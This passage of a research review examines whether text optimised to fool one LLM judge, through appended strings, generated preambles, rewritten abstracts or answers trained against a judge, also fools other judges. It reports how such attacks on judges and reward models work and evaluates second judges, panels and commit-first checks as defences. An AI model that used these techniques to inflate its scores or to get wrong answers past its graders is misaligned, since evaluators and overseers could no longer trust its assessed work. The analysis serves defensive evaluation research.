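| Raina and colleagues | A phrase for any text | Gains of 1.0 and 1.7 points | −24% to 69% of the gain retained |
| Zheng and colleagues | A constant answer | 86.5% wins on unseen questions | 0.4% wins |
| Alazraki and colleagues | A preamble writer | Gain of 0.64 points | 77% of the gain retained |
| Li, Wu and Liu | A pool of short strings | 36.8% of strings work on a second data set | 1.5% to 98.3% of wrong responses accepted |
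| BITE | One edited answer | Not tested | Low success rates |
| PAA | One abstract | Not tested | 31% to 61% of the gain retained |
| Yang, Sha and colleagues | One rewritten paper | Not tested | 62% of the gain retained |

Every reusable method works to some extent on new texts, as intended. In transfer between judges, reusable methods produced both the worst results and the best one, and the single-text searches fell in between. These results give no evidence that reusable tricks as a group transfer better to other judges.

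The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of texts in the search, because the methods differ in almost everything else. The null model inserts text that imitates a prompt, while PAA has to preserve an abstract's meaning, and the judges, tasks and measures also differ. We know of no study that changes only the number of texts and then measures transfer between judges.

Alazraki and colleagues came closest to testing this. They normally gave the preamble writer the question so that it could tailor each preamble, but in one variant they trained it without the question, so it had to write generic ones. The generic preambles kept 73% to 89% of the tailored preambles' gain, depending on the answering model. However, both versions learned from many questions, and only Command R+ scored the answers produced with generic preambles. Scoring those answers with GPT-3.5 would have shown whether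 generic preambles lose less of their gain when the judge changes.

*AdvJudge-Zero* suggests that the source of the candidate strings may matter more than whether the search targets many questions or one. Strings found on other models fooled Omni-Judge on nearly all the questions in three data sets. When Li, Wu and Liu ran the search on Omni-Judge itself, it produced 526 strings, but 491 contained a correct answer and each of the other 35 worked on only one question. Omni-Judge's own continuations were mostly attempts to answer the question, while the general-purpose models also produced fragments of chat formatting. In both cases the search looked for strings that worked on many questions, but it could only choose from what the model proposed.

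BITE would suit a cleaner test, because its eight edits can be applied to any answer. One search would pick the best sequence of edits for each answer. A second would pick the sequence with the highest average score over 100 answers, and researchers would then apply it to 100 new ones. Both searches would use the same target judge, helper model and number of queries per answer, and the target judge and a second judge would score all the results afresh. Any difference in how much of the gain carries over to the second judge would then come from whether the edits were chosen for one answer or for many.

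### Older tricks and newer judges

The phrases from FlanT5 raised the scores given by the somewhat newer Command R+ by only 0.09 to 0.12 points out of 10 for answers from three different models. Zheng and colleagues also adapted Raina and colleagues' word search to GPT-4, and the resulting phrase won 0.0% of comparisons. The test was very hard because the phrase had to beat a real answer by itself instead of improving one.

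But newer judges are not always harder to fool. Li, Wu and Liu tested ten strings that an earlier project, Master-RM, had picked by hand. At least one of the ten made Qwen2.5-7B accept a wrong response on 50% of questions, averaged over the four data sets. The figures for the newer Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B were 89% and 86%. The strings had almost no effect on four judges trained specifically to check answers, which suggests that training for the task matters more than a model's age.

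These strings replaced the whole response, which makes the test unrealistic. When Li, Wu and Liu instead appended strings from their own search to a wrong answer, at least one string fooled Qwen2.5-7B on 3.5% of questions, Qwen3-4B on 8% and Qwen3-30B on 23%. The newer models were again easier to fool, though much less so than before.

Training a judge on known strings helps a lot, including against strings it hasn't seen, but a new search can still find strings that work. After such training, strings from other model families worked on 0.4% of questions with Qwen3-30B, down from 98.3%. A search on two other models then found 3,954 new strings, and at least one of these worked on 10% of questions.

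Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 15 attack methods and ten judge models in their RobustJudge framework. No model family was robust to every attack, and some attacks that used fabricated reasoning or combined several tricks worked across many tasks and models. None of these studies tested the strongest judges of 2026, so how those judges respond to the older tricks is unknown.

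## Which judges share a gain, and what a second judge can catch

How much of a gain carries over depends heavily on the pair of judges. Rewritten papers, for example, kept more of their gain between two Claude models than between Claude and GPT-5 mini. Larger comparisons of models only partly support the idea that judges share gains within a company but not across companies. Most of these comparisons use texts that nobody has optimised, so they show which judges have weaknesses in common but not how much of a particular gain would transfer.

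### Stronger models make more of the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's, Helm. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13%.

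A regression then estimated what makes two models agree in this way. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much as the company. The questions may explain part of this. Strong models get few questions wrong, and those few may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

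Such similarity affects judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured how similar each judge was to each model with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was the more accurate of the two. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the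 models become more capable.

If this trend has continued, a convincing error should transfer more easily between the strong judges of 2026 than between the older judges used in most transfer tests. The trend may not extend to style, since two models can make the same mistakes in chemistry and still disagree about headers and emojis. BITE's gains came mostly from presentation.

### Tastes that pass through training data

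Judges can also share preferences because one model was trained on another's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against one another. If a judge favours the student trained on that judge's answers, its preferences have leaked through the training data.

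The leakage score compares two judges, each of which wrote the training data for one student. Suppose a student wins 60% of its comparisons according to the judge that wrote its training data and 40% according to the other. The average is 50%, and the first judge's figure is 20% above that. The leakage score averages this excess across the two students, so it is zero if the judges give each student the same win rate.

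Li, Sun and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

Judges trained on another judge's answers acquired most of its preferences, while judges that had only a company name in common shared very few. This makes it plausible that some judges acquired Qwen's preferences from its outputs, as Yang and colleagues suggested, which would help explain why answers that BITE optimised against Qwen often succeeded with other judges.

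In the main test, where each judge had written its own student's training data, the score was between 16% and 28% for every pair that included Gemini, but only −0.1% or 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama, depending on the kind of student. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, yet GPT-4o rated Llama's student about as highly as Llama did, and vice versa. A text fitted to GPT-4o's style should therefore keep more of its gain with Llama than with Gemini, although nobody has tested this with a search.

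Much of the leakage is stylistic. In a later test, Li, Sun and colleagues had another model neutralise the students' style before judging, and the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format had nearly the same effect.

Judges with a common origin can still have different weaknesses, though. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared a model trained to check maths answers with the model it was built from. The checker accepted one meaningless answer on 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it on only 13%, even though the checker was more accurate on a standard test. Further training can evidently make a weakness much worse.

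### One model with several prompts

If a second judge from another company is too expensive, the same model with a different prompt may seem like a reasonable substitute. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, varied both the model and the prompt, combining seven models from different companies with three prompts. The resulting 21 judges checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver".

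The errors of one model under two different prompts had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges built on different models. Changing the prompt therefore changes a model's verdicts quite often, but using a different model gives a more independent opinion. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time.

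Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that sharing a company mattered less. Nine judges from seven companies classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The errors of two judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, barely higher than the average of 0.39 for judges from different companies. In each of the three most similar pairs, the judges were from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shared difficulty explains little of the correlation between judges, because the average fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty.

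When Kohli reworded the instructions for all nine judges, the correlation didn't change. Asking them to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli gave every judge the same new prompt, which tested whether a prompt makes different models more alike, so these findings don't conflict with the result from Amazon.

The correlation r also shows how many independent opinions a panel of k judges is worth:

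effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and three judges to about 1.7. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6. On all four data sets Kohli used, the best single judge did about as well as the full panel or better.

These correlations compare verdicts on different items. Landesberg showed with GPT-5 that agreement across texts can be much higher than agreement across versions of the same text, so none of these figures can be used to measure the retained gain.

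### Wrong answers that fooled Qwen, scored by Llama

Wang measured directly whether wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5 judges also fooled Llama 3.2 3B, which scored them after training. The answers came from a small model trained on many maths problems to satisfy a Qwen2.5 judge, so they reflect learned habits rather than a search over a single text.

The measure is the fooled fraction:

h = (F − F0) / (1 − F0)

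F0 is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted before training, and F is the share it accepts now. The fraction (F − F0)/(1 − F0) is 0 if the judge accepts as many as before and 1 if it accepts all of them. A negative value means the judge has become harder to fool. Dividing by 1 − F0 makes lenient and strict judges easier to compare, because if a judge already accepted 80% of wrong answers, that share can rise by only 20 percentage points.

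Wang trained two writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. When their answers had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, Llama's fooled fraction was 0.05 for the smaller writer and −0.18 for the larger. These fractions imply that the share of wrong answers Llama accepted rose from 45% before training to about 48% for the smaller writer, and fell from 54% to about 46% for the larger. When the answers had fooled the 3-billion or 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Llama's fooled fraction was between 0.07 and 0.36. The highest fraction implies that Llama accepted about 65% or 71% of wrong answers, depending on the writer.

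Two features of the test probably make transfer look stronger than it was. Llama scored only wrong answers that a Qwen judge had accepted, but the starting rate covers all wrong answers. If the two judges' errors are correlated, Llama would have accepted the selected answers more often than average even without training. Wang also notes that the figures for the 7-billion-parameter judge include some correct answers that the answer-checking program wrongly marked as incorrect.

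Errors that fooled the smallest judge may have transferred so poorly because that judge stopped giving useful feedback. Late in training it accepted at least 98% of all wrong answers, so the writing model was under little pressure to make them convincing to other judges. A judge that still rejects many wrong answers keeps pushing the writer to disguise its errors better. Cruder arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because arithmetic slips were about equally common under all three Qwen judges, at 9 to 12 of every 40 answers examined.

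Wang cites a self-play experiment from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Converting its acceptance rates to the same measure gives 0.73 for the Qwen3 4B judge that supplied the training signal, 0.60 and 0.46 for larger Qwen judges, 0.65 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen family, the fraction fell as the judge grew. Here too, the company that made a judge is a poor predictor of how much it is fooled, since Gemma was fooled more than either of the larger Qwen models.

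### Lenient and strict judges

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two searches for instructions for answering Swiss law exam questions, one guided by a lenient judge (Qwen3 32B) and the other by a strict judge (DeepSeek-V3). In each of six rounds, a model read the judge's comments on weak answers and rewrote the instructions, and the search kept the best-scoring instructions. The table gives the gains for four answering models on 2,541 new questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

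| Answering model | Lenient search, lenient judge | Lenient search, strict judge | Strict search, strict judge | Strict search, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Average | 5.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Instructions optimised with the lenient judge gained, on average, 116% as much with the strict judge as with the lenient one. Instructions optimised with the strict judge kept 73% of their gain when the lenient judge scored them. For three of the four answering models, optimising with the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores more than optimising with the strict judge did.

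Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' comments. The strict judge's comments were mostly about things an answer should have left out. They led to narrow prohibitions and references to particular statutes, which didn't help much on other questions. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to general advice on structuring a legal analysis. Because a lenient judge rewards a wider range of answers, a search guided by it can find improvements that also raise a strict judge's scores.

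The wording of the optimised instructions fits this explanation, but leniency may not be the whole cause. DeepSeek's scores also seem to move more easily. In the linear model of judges' tastes, the two retained gains give a cos θ of √(1.16 × 0.73), or 0.92, so these judges have very similar tastes. The same model implies that a given change moves DeepSeek's scores about 1.3 times as much as Qwen's, which alone would make gains appear to transfer better to DeepSeek than from it. One judge of each kind isn't enough to separate leniency from the other differences between Qwen and DeepSeek.

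The result also concerns reusable instructions and a search that uses the judge's comments. BITE and PAA use only scores, so a strict judge's narrow advice can't affect them. A strict judge could still hinder them by giving most versions the same low score, which leaves little to guide the search.

Some of the transferred gain was probably a real improvement. Elganayni and colleagues examined the ten questions with the largest gains and found that weak answers had become more detailed and legally plausible. All ten answers had also become longer.

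### False alarms from a second judge

When part of a gain fails to transfer, it leaves a gap between the two judges' scores. A large gap could serve as a warning sign, but ordinary texts produce gaps too, so a check needs a baseline for how far the two judges normally differ on similar texts. A rule that flagged every disagreement among Kohli's nine judges would have flagged 681 of 1,000 ordinary items. That rate is probably higher than usual, because the sample deliberately included many items on which people also disagree.

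Suppose a platform receives 1,000 texts, and the authors of 50 of them have optimised their text against judge A. The platform subtracts B's score from A's and corrects for the judges' average difference in leniency. For the 950 ordinary texts, the remaining gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of one point. For the optimised texts, the search has added 1.4 points to the gap, as in the example at the start, where A's score rose by 2.0 points and B's by 0.6. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the platform will get these results:

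| Flag a text if the gap exceeds | Ordinary texts flagged | Optimised texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 151 of 950 | 33 of 50 | 18% |
| 2 points | 22 of 950 | 14 of 50 | 39% |

With the lower threshold, more than four out of five flags are false alarms. With the higher threshold, the platform catches half as many optimised texts, and most flags are still false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were optimised, about one flag in nine would be correct even with the higher threshold.

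The check works better if the judges can also score the original text. Subtracting the original's gap from the revision's removes any lasting disagreement about the subject or the author's argument. Suppose this reduces the standard deviation for ordinary revisions to half a point. A threshold of one point would then flag 22 ordinary texts and 39 optimised ones, so nearly two thirds of the flags would be right. A platform rarely has the original, but a developer who ran the search does, and can use the second judge to estimate how much of the gain to believe.

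The baseline should include texts that a language model has polished without any search. If judge A scores polished prose higher than judge B does, every such text will show a gap, and a baseline of unpolished texts would make ordinary editing look suspicious. A large gap is therefore a reason to have a person read the text, but it isn't evidence that the author did anything wrong.

A second judge also can't detect the part of a gain that transfers to it. The papers that Yang, Sha and colleagues optimised for Sonnet 4.5 gained even more with Sonnet 4, so a check for a smaller gain with Sonnet 4 would have found the opposite. The most useful second judge makes errors that correlate little with the first judge's, and the evidence on company names suggests measuring that correlation instead of assuming it is low.

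### Why a panel can approve the same wrong answer

A stricter check is to require several judges to agree. Zhou tested this on the wrong answers from self-play, using a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B all accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training. After training, it accepted 65% on average across three runs, and 55% in the run with the smallest increase. It could also barely tell correct answers from wrong ones by then, as the gap between its acceptance rates for the two had fallen from 31 percentage points to 9.

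All three judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers after the training, mostly because each judge was lenient on its own. Separately, they accepted 91%, 57% and 92%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 48%. The remaining seven points or so come from the judges' tendency to accept the same answers. But this calculation takes the individual acceptance rates as given, and all three rose during the same training.

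Zhou explains this by the signal that the judges share, which is the answer's plausibility, s. If q_i(s), judge i's probability of accepting a wrong answer, never falls as s rises, and the judges are otherwise independent, the share of wrong answers that pass a unanimous panel is

average of [q_1(s) × q_2(s) × q_3(s)] ≥ F_1 × F_2 × F_3

where F_i is the share of wrong answers that judge i accepts on its own. The panel can do no better than independent judges would, because the answers that one judge is likely to accept are also the ones the others are likely to accept.

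For example, suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts these with probability 0.9. The other half look implausible, and each judge accepts them with probability 0.1. Each judge then accepts 50% of the wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers, but here all three accept (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%. If training makes all the wrong answers look plausible, the figure rises to 73%.

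Majority votes and weighted averages have the same problem. Under any rule where an extra vote in favour can't turn acceptance into rejection, wrong answers that become more plausible to the judges pass at least as often as before. When every judge accepts an answer, there is no disagreement to signal an error. Kohli found a similar limit on ordinary items. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

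The argument applies only where judges respond to the same signal in the same direction. Adding special characters to a text may raise its score from Gemini and lower its score from o3-mini, so a panel containing both could reject the edited text. Panels should therefore be better at catching gains that depend on one judge's biases than convincing errors that every judge is likely to accept.

### Making the judge answer first

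Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one worked far better than adding judges. Zhou first told the Qwen judge to recompute the answer independently and to reject the proposed answer if it was uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could see the proposed answer in both cases. This test used only 128 questions, but the rate was the same in a full test on 1,319 questions, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer. In the full test, the judge also still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

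The remedy works because it changes what a wrong answer has to do to pass. If the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Therefore

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy at solving those problems

Qwen solved 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling for a judge working independently at about 0.07, however fluently the proposed answer is worded. The recomputing prompt gave 0.719, about ten times as high, so the judge can't have been working independently, whatever its instructions.

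Making a judge commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the task. In one experiment, a judge chose one of 16 programs, and the gap was measured between its acceptance rate and the share of chosen programs that worked. Committing first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

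The task must also have answers that can be compared. Two correct solutions to a school maths problem end in the same number, but two good abstracts of the same paper may have hardly a sentence in common. If a judge wrote its own abstract first, it could not tell from a mismatch which was better. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or to automated tests, and leaves this to future work. Automated tests would keep the benefit. A rubric would help less, because the judge would still have to decide whether the text meets each criterion, and a plausible passage could sway it.

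The remedy therefore suits some of BITE's objective questions, where better formatting shouldn't raise a wrong answer's score, but not the abstracts that PAA rewrites. It also only detects wrong answers. When Zhou used the independent answers as the training reward, the reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model being trained hardly became more accurate.

### When the search can query the panel

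These checks all assume that the second judge took no part in the search. If the search can query the whole panel, it optimises against the panel and selects for agreement among its members.

The four-part model of a score shows what changes. Suppose each judge has the variances from the earlier example: 0.1 for quality, 0.2 for shared taste, 0.4 for peculiar taste and 0.3 for noise. The search keeps the best of 32 versions by the panel's average score. Averaging over k judges leaves quality and shared taste as they were but divides the variance from peculiar taste and noise by k. An outside judge with the same shared taste then scores the winner:

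| Judges in the panel | Share of the gain retained by the outside judge | Outside judge's rise | Part due to better quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 79% | 1.01 | 0.34 |

Searching against a panel of judges improves the text slightly more than searching against one judge, and the gain carries over much better to an outside judge. But whatever the size of the panel, two thirds of the rise in the outside judge's score still comes from bias it shares with the panel. The outside judge is therefore less likely to detect anything unusual.

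Zhou found this pattern when the unanimous panel supplied the reward during training. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3 14B, which was not used in the training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%. It accepted only 77% after training with a single judge, so adding judges to the reward made the errors more convincing to a judge outside the panel.

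A panel can also make the search less effective. Elganayni and colleagues ran one search against an ensemble that used the lowest score given by any of its judges, and the ensemble's score rose by only 0.79 points out of 100. The resulting instructions gained 0.99 points with Qwen and lost 0.78 with DeepSeek. Their explanation is that the judges' comments conflicted, with one favouring more material and another less. The test covered only one answering model. It also differs from Zhou's because a change to a legal answer can raise one judge's score and lower another's, whereas making a wrong sum look more convincing can raise every judge's score.

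A second judge remains a useful check only if its scores play no part in the search, including the choice of which version to keep. A developer who tries 20 optimised texts and publishes the one that the second judge scores highest is also selecting for that judge's noise and preferences. The published text then needs a score from a judge that had no part in the choice.
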